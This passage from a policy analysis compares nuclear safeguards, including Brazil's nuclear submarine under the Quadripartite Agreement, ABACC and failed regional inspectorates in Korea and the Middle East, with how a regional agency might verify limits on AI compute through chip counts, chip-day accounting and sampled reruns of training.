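Brazil's navy began working towards a nuclear-powered submarine in the late 1970s. The current programme has cost nearly 40 billion reais since 2008 and needed another billion in 2026 to avoid disruption, according to Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*. The NPT does not forbid nuclear propulsion. But when WorldECR (2022) reported on the plan, the only treaty members with such submarines were the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and no one had yet written rules for inspecting any other member's submarine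 fuel.

Submarines are difficult to inspect because they take their uranium out of inspectors' reach for long periods. A hypothetical submarine reactor with 150 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched fuel would contain two significant quantities. Inspectors could measure the fuel before it went into the submarine and after it came out, but in between they would have to trust that it was still there.

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement deals with this through "special procedures". Brazil must tell the IAEA its plans, through ABACC, and promise not to use the uranium for weapons while the procedures apply. It must also keep the IAEA informed of the total amount and composition of the material. Ordinary safeguards resume as soon as the uranium returns to other uses. But the arrangement must not give the IAEA classified knowledge of the activity or a say in whether it goes ahead. Under the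 IAEA's 1973 agreement with Euratom, safeguards do not apply while material is in a permitted military use. Brazil's terms are somewhat stronger on paper because some procedures continue throughout.

How much stronger depends on details that the article leaves open, including when the special period starts. It could begin when the fuel enters the submarine, or earlier, when a factory shapes the uranium into fuel whose design the navy wants to keep secret. The earlier it begins, the more uranium leaves ordinary inspection and the longer it stays out. The parties must also decide what evidence, such as seals on the reactor compartment or checks when the submarine is in port, would replace normal measurements.

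The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) warned that a new class of "nuclear submarine states" would blur the line between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. Critics also fear that a future government could use the exemption to hide the diversion of uranium, and the navy's demand for secrecy makes that harder to rule out. The Rio Times' *Brazil's nuclear submarine development sparks debate with the UN atomic energy agency* reported that the IAEA wanted to apply the same inspection standards as at civilian plants, while the navy wanted to protect its technical data.

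At the 2026 NPT review conference, Brazil argued that the submarine poses no proliferation risk because it will carry conventional weapons and use low enriched uranium. This is a fair point, since the fuel would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb, but Brazil has enrichment plants that could do the work if it decided to break its promises. A working paper that the United Nations published for an earlier review conference describes the submarine, reactor and fuel as entirely Brazilian projects. That makes Brazil's wish to protect the technology easy to understand, but it also means inspectors cannot ask a foreign supplier to confirm what it delivered.

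The talks have been slow. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate special procedures (IAEA, 2024). ABACC and IAEA staff began meeting in late May 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA in Nuclear Submarine Negotiations* (2022). In 2026 Brazil said it was still consulting regularly with both agencies on procedures that would protect naval secrets and let the IAEA confirm that nobody had diverted the fuel. That June the EU noted that consultations with countries planning nuclear-powered submarines were continuing. Nobody appears to have announced a final arrangement.

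The dispute could also reopen the disagreement over the Additional Protocol. According to The Rio Times, diplomats in Vienna told the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* that the IAEA was unlikely to approve the special procedures unless Brazil accepted a new protocol covering the places that handle the fuel and reactor. Accepting would mean giving up a position Brazil has held for decades, and refusing might delay the submarine.

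ABACC has probably made these talks easier. Its Argentine inspectors already check the Brazilian navy's enrichment plants, and Argentina is the neighbour with the strongest reason to worry about a diversion. Brazil might therefore find it easier to show sensitive equipment to ABACC than to a larger international staff. But under Article 13, the arrangement is between Brazil and the IAEA. If ABACC saw more of the fuel than the IAEA did, the IAEA would have to rely on ABACC's findings for material it could not check. The agreement, however, requires the IAEA to make independent measurements when it verifies those findings.

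## Why has the ABACC model rarely been copied?

ABACC is still the world's only two-country nuclear inspectorate, more than thirty years after Brazil and Argentina created it. Officials and researchers have proposed similar agencies for the Korean peninsula, the Middle East and South Asia, but nobody has built one. One possible reason is that few neighbours have the relationship the model requires. Another is that most states had no use for a regional agency because the IAEA was already inspecting them.

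Which explanation is right matters for AI compute, because no worldwide body inspects data centres. If the ABACC model has rarely been copied because the IAEA left regional agencies too little to do, such agencies should have better prospects in AI. If the obstacle is political, it would probably hinder them there too.

### What two ABACC directors thought it took

Peixoto and Fernández Moreno, the two ABACC directors, also told Dunlap in 2014 that the agency was possible because Brazil and Argentina had aligned their technical systems, their political and military leaders had come to trust each other, and both governments were willing to accept an inspection agency's strict rules.

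The technical condition, a common accounting system, is easy to underrate. Inspectors cannot compare two countries' accounts if one records uranium by the container and the other by the batch. Peixoto said that the presidents could decide to create an agency only after experts had worked out a common system.

The directors disagreed about whether the model could be used elsewhere. Peixoto thought parts of it could work even in the Middle East, though he admitted this would be hard if the countries trusted each other less or only some of them had nuclear weapons. Fernández Moreno was more doubtful because she thought the agency grew out of trust that began among engineers and spread upwards, a history that Dunlap calls unique.

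They agreed that many governments are more comfortable joining a nuclear-weapon-free zone, whose members promise not to acquire or host the weapons, than accepting a demanding inspectorate. Dunlap counts 114 countries in such zones. But many of them have little nuclear industry, so they would gain little from their own inspectorate even if they had no objection to one.

Both directors were generalising from one success, so it is hard to tell from their account whether all three conditions are necessary. The failed attempts are a better test.

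### The Korean commission of 1992–93

The two Koreas came closest to creating a second system of mutual nuclear inspection. On 31 December 1991, less than three weeks after Brazil and Argentina signed the Quadripartite Agreement, North and South Korea agreed on a declaration that neither would have nuclear weapons, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants. A Joint Nuclear Control Commission, made up of negotiators from the two governments, was to decide how to verify this. It had no inspectorate of its own.

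Article 4 of the Korean denuclearization declaration, as reproduced by the peace-agreement database PA-X (1992), allowed inspections of "objects selected by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides", so either government could refuse any site. Brazil and Argentina avoided this problem because the Common System covers all nuclear material in both countries, which largely determines where inspectors go.

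The two Koreas' joint nuclear commission began work on 19 March 1992. The two sides had just promised mutual inspections within three months, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Two Koreas Launch Joint Nuclear Committee* reported that the deal did not seem to hold North Korea to a strict schedule. The deal also did not mention Yongbyon, the complex where South Korea suspected the North of building a large reprocessing plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Adds New Demand in Koreans' Nuclear Talks* (1992), North Korea had already tried to widen the commission's job to include joint action against nuclear threats from outside the peninsula, apparently meaning Japan.

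Seongwhun Cheon, a researcher at a South Korean institute for unification, described the two inspection plans in an essay written around 1994, *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective*. South Korea proposed that each side could visit up to 56 places a year, including 20 military bases. Most visits would be to agreed sites, but up to 12 times a year either side could demand a special inspection at 24 hours' notice, which the other could not refuse. North Korea offered to allow inspections at Yongbyon and asked in return to inspect every American military base in the South at the same time.

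North Korea had a reason to ask for inspections of American bases, because the United States had kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. When President Roh Tae-woo announced in December 1991 that none remained, the North replied that he had no authority over the weapons and could not vouch for their removal. South Korea answered that the two sides should exchange inspections, nuclear sites for nuclear sites and bases for bases. North Korea also objected that inspections it could not refuse would violate Article 4, and it was right about the wording. Cheon later advised South Korea to drop its demand for such inspections and North Korea to give up inspecting all the American bases.

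According to the IAEA, its inspectors started work in North Korea in May 1992. The North later refused the agency's request for special inspections, and the United States and South Korea resumed Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise they had cancelled for 1992. The commission's talks stopped early in 1993, and that March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization* describes the commission as stalled since then.

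Cheon blamed the near-total lack of trust, North Korea's aversion to openness, and both sides' limited ability to monitor each other independently. Verification therefore depended on visits, the most intrusive form of checking. The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted visits only after years of hotlines, notifications and data exchanges. Brazil and Argentina had no spy satellites either, but their presidents had toured each other's enrichment plants before any inspector arrived. So the lack of satellites probably matters most when governments are also unwilling to accept visits.

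### Would better preparation have helped?

In *Applying ABACC Experiences to the Korean Peninsula*, a 2001 workshop paper, Cheon argued that the two Koreas had been wrong to agree on inspections before building any confidence. He proposed starting with small confidence-building measures, followed by mutual inspections of nuclear sites but not military bases. The two countries would then create a Korean version of ABACC and finally bring in the IAEA through a four-party agreement. The Korean agency would be stronger than ABACC because it could order special inspections itself and would control the supply of all nuclear material in both countries.

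Another participant, drawing on the experience of Brazil and Argentina, thought Cheon had separated the stages too sharply. Before inspections can begin, the two sides have to exchange lists of plants and material and make preliminary visits, and he thought this work builds confidence. He suggested that the Koreas start preparing for the inspections they had already promised. A Brazilian participant added that they would need a place to settle problems, as Brazil and Argentina do at ABACC's headquarters.

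A political scientist in the audience doubted that procedure was the difficulty, suggesting that states that want an agreement can work out the procedure. He pointed out that Brazil and Argentina had competed, but neither had feared that the other would destroy it.

His objection has become stronger, because North Korea now has nuclear weapons. ABACC verifies that two countries without such weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, so a Korean version could do the same only after the North had disarmed. An article in War on the Rocks acknowledged this difference but argued that the process that led to ABACC could still guide the two governments. North and South Korea signed a far-reaching military confidence-building agreement in 2018. But SIPRI's *Clearing the path for nuclear disarmament* (2025) warned that both sides had pre-emptive military doctrines that lower the threshold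 for using nuclear weapons.

South Korea has at least stayed in contact with ABACC. Its nuclear control institute signed a cooperation agreement with the agency in 2006 that provides for exchanges of information and short visits to safeguarded plants. The agreement was still renewing every two years when Dunlap wrote in 2022.

### The Middle East and South Asia

Israel has shown more interest in ABACC than one might expect of a country outside the NPT. *Argentina and Brazil* (1997), by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, records that the Institute sponsored seminars on the South American experience in Israel in 1996 and in Cairo in 1997. The speakers in Israel included the defence ministry's head of arms control and the director general of the atomic energy commission, according to the Institute's 1996 programme. A participant in the 2001 Korean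 workshop, who had been involved in the Middle Eastern ones, recalled that Israel was the most interested country. He said Israeli officials would not believe an IAEA finding that Iran had no nuclear weapons, and wanted their own people among the inspectors.

In the Middle East, the obstacle is that Israel has nuclear weapons, which it does not officially acknowledge, and its neighbours do not. Egypt wants a zone free of weapons of mass destruction to close that gap, while Israel sees the negotiations as a way to normalise relations with Arab states, according to Chatham House (2017). A conference on the zone planned for 2012 never took place. Israel and the United States stayed away when the UN held one in November 2019, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Seizing opportunities and playing the long game* (2020). Ahram Online's *A roadmap for a WMD-free Middle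 East* still recommends ABACC as a model for verification between rivals, but inspectors could not apply its rules to Israel unless Israel first gave up its weapons.

India and Pakistan are more evenly matched, since both have nuclear weapons, so Dunlap wonders whether the model might suit them better. He thinks technical cooperation on safeguards is plausible, and he counts their decades as nuclear-armed neighbours as some progress towards mutual confidence. But they may have avoided nuclear war mainly because each fears the other's weapons. He considers a lack of will to accept inspections the biggest obstacle. A joint agency would also need a different purpose from ABACC's, because both governments deliberately put nuclear material into weapons. It could perhaps cover only civil plants, but that would leave out the material each side worries about most.

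### Three small states that pool their inspectors

The closest thing to a recent success is the Benelux Arms Control Agency, which is outside the nuclear field. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed it by merging their national arms control units, and have worked together this way since 2014. *Cooperation in an Era of Confrontation* (Verstraete, 2025) describes it as essentially a shared early warning system for conventional weapons. The joint unit works from Peutie in Belgium under a steering group from all three countries.

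The agency's work comes from agreements that the three states share with many others. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks and other heavy weapons, the Open Skies Treaty allows unarmed observation flights, and the Vienna Document requires states to report on their forces and let others observe large exercises. The agency sends inspectors abroad and helps with inspections by non-NATO states in the Benelux countries. It took part in monitoring missions in Ukraine before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In September 2024 the three states showed a visiting European delegation a Belgian motorised brigade and Dutch F-35 fighters, because the Vienna Document requires them to host such a visit every five years.

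Verstraete argues that pooling lets small states keep their expertise while larger powers abandon arms control, and gives them a stronger voice. He wants the members to add staff, test AI and other new technologies for verification, and extend the agency's work to weapons of mass destruction. Belgium's defence ministry has called the agency a prime example of international cooperation. Both sources are sympathetic to the agency, since Belgium is a member and an agency officer commented on Verstraete's draft. Verstraete gives no staff numbers or budget, so it is unclear how much the three countries save.

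The agency's members, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, pool inspectors to check other countries' forces. Verstraete does not describe them inspecting each other, the kind of inspection ABACC carries out. The three are close allies, so the agency never had to overcome the suspicion that defeated the Korean commission. It also depends on treaties that its members cannot preserve by themselves. Russia left Open Skies in 2021 and the conventional forces treaty in 2023, and NATO members then suspended the latter. For middle powers, the agency is encouraging evidence that a few states can run one inspectorate together, but it shows little about whether they would report unwelcome findings to each other.

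### From uranium to lithium

ABACC's methods are easier to copy than the agency itself. Luers notes that some experts hesitate about copying the institution, but she thinks other regions could use some of its techniques. She also thinks its expertise in sampling and remote monitoring could help create an inspectorate for nuclear disarmament. She reports a proposal that ABACC take over the IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear activity in the region, but ABACC would be poorly suited to this because it has no intelligence sources and its members reject the Additional Protocol.

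The most detailed recent proposal to copy ABACC is for critical minerals, and it again involves Brazil and Argentina. Argentina has large lithium reserves, and Brazil produces more than 90% of the world's niobium, a metal used in high-strength alloys. Chinese companies have a strong position in Argentine lithium. *Hacia una autonomía estratégica regional* (Bachelin Sena, 2026), published by an Argentine foreign policy council, proposes a joint agency that would certify where minerals come from, help to finance refining, and coordinate research on seabed deposits. Six to eight senior experts would run it, serving staggered five-year terms that did not follow either country's elections. The two governments would share an initial budget of $2–3 million a year, about half of ABACC's.

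Bachelin Sena warns that ABACC's logic would not automatically carry over to a minerals agency. In his account, Brazil and Argentina kept sending inspectors because both found the alternative, an unrestrained arms race, unacceptable. No comparable threat would keep members committed to a minerals agency, so it would have to provide benefits early, for example by making it cheaper for mining companies to prove to buyers where their lithium came from.

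CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, a shorter article from a Brazilian institute, makes much the same argument but recommends starting with joint working groups on certification and creating a permanent body only if pilot projects produce returns. It finds that the conditions behind ABACC "do not map neatly" onto minerals, where the two countries compete for profits. The two countries' record outside safeguards supports this caution. Their joint ocean-monitoring satellite is years late, with a launch now expected in 2027, and Brazil's planned research reactor, on which they cooperate, was still in contract talks more than a decade after it was conceived.

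Both articles probably overstate how much the fear of an arms race mattered, since outside pressure seems to have done more to make the two governments accept inspection. Foreign buyers who want proof of origin might create a milder form of that pressure for a minerals agency. If even Brazil and Argentina cannot easily repeat ABACC in a new field, their habit of cooperation was only part of why it worked.

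### Unusual politics, or an IAEA that was enough?

The IAEA explanation accounts well for the many states that never tried to copy ABACC. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, points out that Euratom existed before NPT safeguards did, and that ABACC laid the foundation for its members to join the treaty. Both agencies therefore began where the IAEA was not yet inspecting everything. A state that has already accepted full IAEA safeguards would be paying for a second set of inspectors, and Europe's experience suggests that they would duplicate much of the IAEA's work. Canada and Mexico, for example, both run nuclear power stations under IAEA safeguards and have no obvious reason to inspect each other.

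This explanation is much weaker where someone did want a regional system. Both Koreas were NPT members, and South Korea had accepted full IAEA inspection since 1975. The United States still pressed them to inspect each other, because Iraq had exposed the IAEA's limits. Cheon also thought Korean inspectors would notice things that foreigners missed, because they shared a language, and could visit uranium mines that the IAEA did not cover. Israel was interested in ABACC because it distrusted the IAEA. In both regions, disputes over weapons, military bases and diplomatic recognition hindered a regional system.

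The failed attempts therefore support the political explanation, although they are few and each has its own history. They are consistent with the directors' conditions on confidence and willingness to accept inspection, but provide little evidence about technical alignment, because no talks got far enough to test it. States with good relations rarely doubted each other enough to pay for an inspectorate, while hostile states would not let inspectors in. Brazil and Argentina were friendly enough to open their plants, but they had rejected the NPT and needed another way to convince outsiders that their nuclear programmes were peaceful.

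Friendly states have not bothered with regional nuclear agencies partly because the IAEA exists. That reason would not apply to compute without an equivalent agency. Peixoto and Fernández Moreno expected it to weaken in the nuclear field too, because they thought that within about thirty years the IAEA might have too many plants to inspect and need regional help. But the lack of an IAEA for compute would not make hostile states any more willing to open their data centres to each other.

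## What would a regional agency check if the commitment concerned AI compute?

With the tools available in 2026, inspectors from a neighbouring country who had site access and a list of serial numbers could confirm that a data centre holds the chips its owner has declared. They could not reliably establish what those chips were computing, because most of the equipment needed has been described by researchers but not yet built.

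Suppose a few states on good terms agree that each will declare every site with more than 1,000 high-end AI chips, and that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP unless the group approves. Studies of AI verification usually address a worldwide regime or a deal between the United States and China, so applying them to an agency like ABACC requires inference.

The basic method is compute accounting, which means checking that permitted work explains all large-scale use of AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chose to account for chips because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space. They divide the job into four checks:

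- The chips did the work their users declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

A careful cheater would target the weakest of the four checks, so doing the other three well would not help much. Visits to declared sites can contribute to all four. For the last, inspectors can look for undeclared chips in known data centres and check that declared chips have not gone to secret ones, but they also need other ways to find secret sites.

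### How many missing chips would matter?

A convenient unit is the chip-day, one chip working for one day. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, rarely reaches that speed in training. If it averages 35% of its top speed, it does 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400, or about 3 × 10^19, FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 3.3 million chip-days.

| Chips used | Time to finish the run |
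|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 33 days |
| 37,000 | 89 days |
| 10,000 | 331 days |
| 1,000 | about 9 years |

A cheat would need about 9,000 chips to finish the run within a year. That is the nearest equivalent to a significant quantity, but it depends on the time limit, because 4,500 chips could do the same run in two years. Chips three times as fast would cut the 9,000 to 3,000, so an agency would do better to define its unit by total computing speed than by number of chips.

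Small violations could also add up. A government might remove 5,000 chips from one site and misuse 5,000 at another, keeping each below the alarm level. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. Here, 4,500 missing chips would then be enough to concern the agency.

Larger sites would need more frequent inspections. At a site with 100,000 chips, quarterly visits could miss a forbidden run, because the operator could finish it in 33 days and return the chips to ordinary work. Monthly visits would ensure that at least one fell during the run. At a site with 10,000 chips, two visits a year would be enough. For similar reasons, the IAEA checks plutonium more often than low enriched uranium. But a visit during a run only helps if the inspector can recognise the run. If the chips kept records that inspectors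 could trust, visits could be less frequent.

### Nuclear steps and their counterparts

| Nuclear step | Counterpart for AI chips | What visiting inspectors could do in 2026 | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare plants and material | Declare sites and chips | Compare the building with the list | A treaty duty to file the list |
| Take a yearly inventory | Check serial numbers | Ask to see randomly chosen chips | Chips that report their own location |
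| Report changes in stock | Account for chip time | Read the operator's logs and interview staff | Tamper-resistant logs on the chips |
| Use seals and cameras | Use seals, cameras and meters | Seal switched-off equipment and watch the exits | Monitoring devices that both sides trust |
| Send samples to a laboratory | Rerun part of a declared training run | Very little | A computing centre that both sides trust |
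| Draw a conclusion | Draw a conclusion | Report whether declared chips are present | Report that no forbidden run took place |

### Declaring the chips and counting them

Declaration is mostly a legal problem. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI version of each of 24 IAEA tools. The itemised list of material at a nuclear plant becomes a confidential "hardware inventory report" covering chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the information. A small group of states could give their own agency that power by treaty, so this obstacle is smaller for them than for the world as a whole.

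Krawec rates two other tools more highly. Companies could voluntarily report more about their models and computing than they already do in the documents they publish with new models. Governments or researchers could build a shared database of public information, such as company announcements and shipping records. The IAEA has one for nuclear matters that automatically collects new items twice a day. A regional agency could start building an AI version without permission from data centre operators.

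Inspectors could start counting chips almost as soon as governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect removals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously.

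Baker's 2023 study sketches how the visits could work. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the declared list, and the operator would have to produce those chips. They would also count the chips in server rooms and search rooms that supposedly contain none, while colleagues watched the exits so that staff could not move equipment during the visit. Requiring each chip to stay at a site for a minimum period would stop operators from claiming that the requested chips had left the day before. When chips wear out, inspectors could watch their destruction, or the rules could require operators to store them until they were obsolete.

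Inspectors need to check only a tiny fraction of the chips, provided that they choose serial numbers at random and the operator cannot predict which ones. If 9,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, each serial number chosen would have a 91% chance of belonging to a chip that was still there. The chance that 25 chosen chips would all be there is 0.91 to the 25th power, or about 9%. With 50 chips, it falls below 1%.

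The operator might instead show inspectors a different chip with a forged number. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where inspectors can read it digitally and by eye. Inspectors would also look for physical damage, since most ways of tampering with a chip leave marks. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year this way. At that rate, 50 chips would take two or three weeks. Reading the numbers alone would presumably be much faster.

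Chips could eventually do some of this themselves by exchanging signals with servers around the world and proving their rough location from the response times. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

Manufacturers' sales records offer another check on declarations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Tracking new chips should be easier than finding the owners of the rest because chips, unlike uranium, pass through a production bottleneck. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors.

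### Accounting for chip time

Inspectors who confirm that the chips are present still don't know how the chips were used between visits. The closest equivalent to ABACC's material balance would be a balance of chip-days. The figures below are an invented example for a site with 100,000 chips over 90 days.

| | Chip-days |
|---|---:|
| Available | 9,000,000 |
| Minus declared training | 4,000,000 |
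| Minus declared services for users | 3,500,000 |
| Minus repairs and idle time | 1,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 500,000 |

The unexplained time is enough for about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit. Four such quarters would leave 2 million chip-days unexplained, still less than the 3.3 million that a forbidden run needs. But if the operator had also falsely reported chips as idle, it could hide 1.5 million chip-days of computing each quarter and finish the run during the third. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained time over a long period and check the claims about idle chips as well as busy ones.

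An operator could also exaggerate how much compute permitted work used. If an approved training run took 2.5 million chip-days and the operator reported 4 million, the entry could look honest while hiding 1.5 million chip-days of other use. To catch this, inspectors would need to estimate how efficiently the work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

A visiting inspector in 2026 could read the operator's logs, compare them with electricity bills and interview staff separately. This would catch careless or contradictory records. An engineer who runs a similar data centre in their own country might also notice an implausible amount of idle time, much as ABACC's inspectors know what is normal in a fuel factory. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple because they need no new technology. However, their success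 depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

To go further, inspectors would need records that the operator cannot rewrite. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods, from satellite images to automatic reporting by chips, and concludes that data centre inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept activity logs.

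Shavit proposes a way to make such logs. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, on average once every ten days, software built into the chip would copy those weights to storage and record a short digital fingerprint of them. An inspector who later chose that chip could read the fingerprint and ask the developer for the matching training records. A developer that had run a forbidden model would have to produce incriminating records, fake convincing ones or explain why the records were missing.

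Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to have a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, they would have to examine 60 chips a year if the owner has 100,000, and about 6,000 if the owner has 10 million. For a run the size of GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, an owner with 10 million chips would need 2.4 million of them examined each year. Small runs are harder to catch because they leave traces on fewer chips, and checking for them would overwhelm any inspectorate. The calculation assumes that a violator uses twice the permitted compute, so states that wanted to catch runs of 10^26 FLOP would have to set the limit at half that.

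Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, could police training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide. That estimate assumes 10 million chips. Epoch counts twice as many, which would require about 460 inspectors if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. A regional agency would need far fewer, but its figures would depend on the same untested logging system. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The software also cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt at first.

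### Seals, meters and cables

Seals would work only for chips that are switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to power down hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. ABACC's inspectors could seal a switched-off server rack with little extra training.

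Inspectors could check working chips with a power meter. Wasil and colleagues think they could convert a site's energy use into a rough estimate of its FLOP, though perhaps only accurately enough to reveal large violations. A meter could expose the time falsely reported as idle in the invented balance, since busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. It would be less useful for telling a forbidden training run from an approved one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably identify workloads if a well-resourced state tried to disguise them.

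The agency may learn more from the cables between chips. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips answering users' written questions can work in smaller groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The site could then serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

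Peer inspectors could check much of this by looking at cables and network equipment, without seeing any software, an arrangement similar to the compromise over the covered centrifuges at Resende. The limit would also be fairly strict. At the speed used above, 128 chips working alone for a year would do about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the example threshold. But sites that legitimately train large models could not accept such a restriction, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken it.

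### Rerunning a sample of the work

Where ABACC analyzes samples in a laboratory, inspectors could repeat a small part of a declared training run. In this method, which researchers call proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the training data and settings. Inspectors choose a few pairs of consecutive copies, repeat the training between each pair and check that they get almost the same result. Small differences are normal because the hardware introduces some variation.

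Inspectors would need about 33,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for just over a month, to repeat 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run. That is a lot of equipment for an agency on ABACC's budget. ABACC could borrow laboratories that already existed in Argentina and Brazil, but a compute agency would have to find or build a computing centre that every member trusted.

The test is also not yet reliable. Shavit notes that other researchers have produced fake records that passed the original version. He adds that a developer hiding a forbidden run would have an advantage over an ordinary forger because it would hold the true records. It might help to make developers register their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know what the chips will record. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

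In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a computing centre that all parties have checked. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. The five years are a forecast and would start only when somebody funded the work.

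Scher and Thiergart similarly say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They are more hopeful about what governments could do in the meantime, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Friendly states might find it easier than rivals to allow such access.

### What the agency could report

An agency that started in 2026 could honestly report that it had found the chips it asked to see and no sign that other chips had left. It could add that the operators' records left too little unexplained time for a forbidden run, while making clear that it could not fully test those records. It could not report that no forbidden run had taken place. The IAEA similarly draws a narrower conclusion for states without an Additional Protocol.

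The agency would also need a procedure for doubtful results. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, closer monitoring of the site, a temporary pause in its computing and finally partial penalties. A joint secretariat could probably manage the early steps alone. A pause would cost the owner a great deal of money, so governments would probably want to make that decision themselves.

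### Where chips differ from uranium

A reactor uses up its fuel, but a chip can be reused as soon as it finishes a job. If an operator lent 100,000 chips to a secret project for five weeks and then returned them, the yearly count would show none missing. Inventories are therefore less informative for chips than for uranium, and the agency would have to rely more on evidence of what happened between visits.

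The same unmodified chips can also do both permitted and forbidden work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces to tell the two apart. Rules about what a model can do would be even harder to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count and measure without being as capable as the people they inspect, but that people verifying AI capabilities cannot. A small agency therefore has good reason to begin with limits on chips and FLOP, even though these are only rough measures of danger.

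A company outside the region could rent chips in a member state, and an inspector in the server room could not tell who was using them. The agency would need the cloud provider's customer records, but the provider might not know who was behind a shell company. Baker and colleagues suggest expecting providers and host governments to report violations themselves, so that a failure to report would count against them.

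Developers could also split a run between countries. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could together finish the example run in about three months. If only two were in member states, inspectors would see less than a third of the work, and no single site would look alarming. Members could require operators to declare the size of the whole run, including the part done outside the member states, but they could not inspect that part.

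Better algorithms would make the limit less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take an eighth of that in three years, and could be trained in a year on 1,100 chips instead of 9,000. Inspectors looking for 1,100 missing chips among 100,000 would have to check about 200 of them, instead of 25, for the same 90% chance of detecting that any were missing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring declared sites remains feasible as thresholds fall, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually, but that it gets more expensive. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely, but think it could give governments time to prepare defences while few developers have the newest systems.

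A missed violation would also be harder to undo. Inspectors who discover that plutonium is missing can still look for it, but once a developer has finished a forbidden model, anyone with the file can copy it undetectably and, as Shavit notes, may be able to run it on consumer hardware. Discovering the violation late would still justify penalties but might not contain the danger.

### Inspecting without stealing secrets

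A data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, the code used to train them and the private data of thousands of customers. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas someone who learns a centrifuge's design still has to build the machine. ABACC's practice of borrowing inspectors from the neighbouring country's industry would therefore be riskier in data centres, where a visiting engineer might work for a competitor.

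Most chip counting can avoid exposing sensitive information. Baker and colleagues regard information about who owns chips as much less sensitive than information about how the owners use them, and an inspector checking serial numbers does not need to see any files. If an owner does not want foreign inspectors in the building, Shavit suggests removing the storage drives and taking the selected chips to a neutral site. Removing 50 chips for a week would take away 350 chip-days, or 0.05% of a 100,000-chip site's weekly capacity. Inspectors would have to guard the chips in transit so that nobody could swap them.

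Checking the work itself is harder, because the evidence inspectors need is largely what the owner wants to protect. Researchers have proposed three main ways around this:

- **A trusted computing centre.** The developer first gives inspectors only digital fingerprints of its records. It later loads the real records into a centre with no outside connection, where an agreed program checks them against the fingerprints and reruns samples of the training. This depends on both the unfinished rerunning methods and a centre that nobody has yet built for the purpose.
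- **Confidential Computing.** Security features in the chip let an approved program read encrypted data without showing it to either side, and the chip signs the result. Nvidia and others already sell versions of this. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But they expect that capable attackers could break the current versions.
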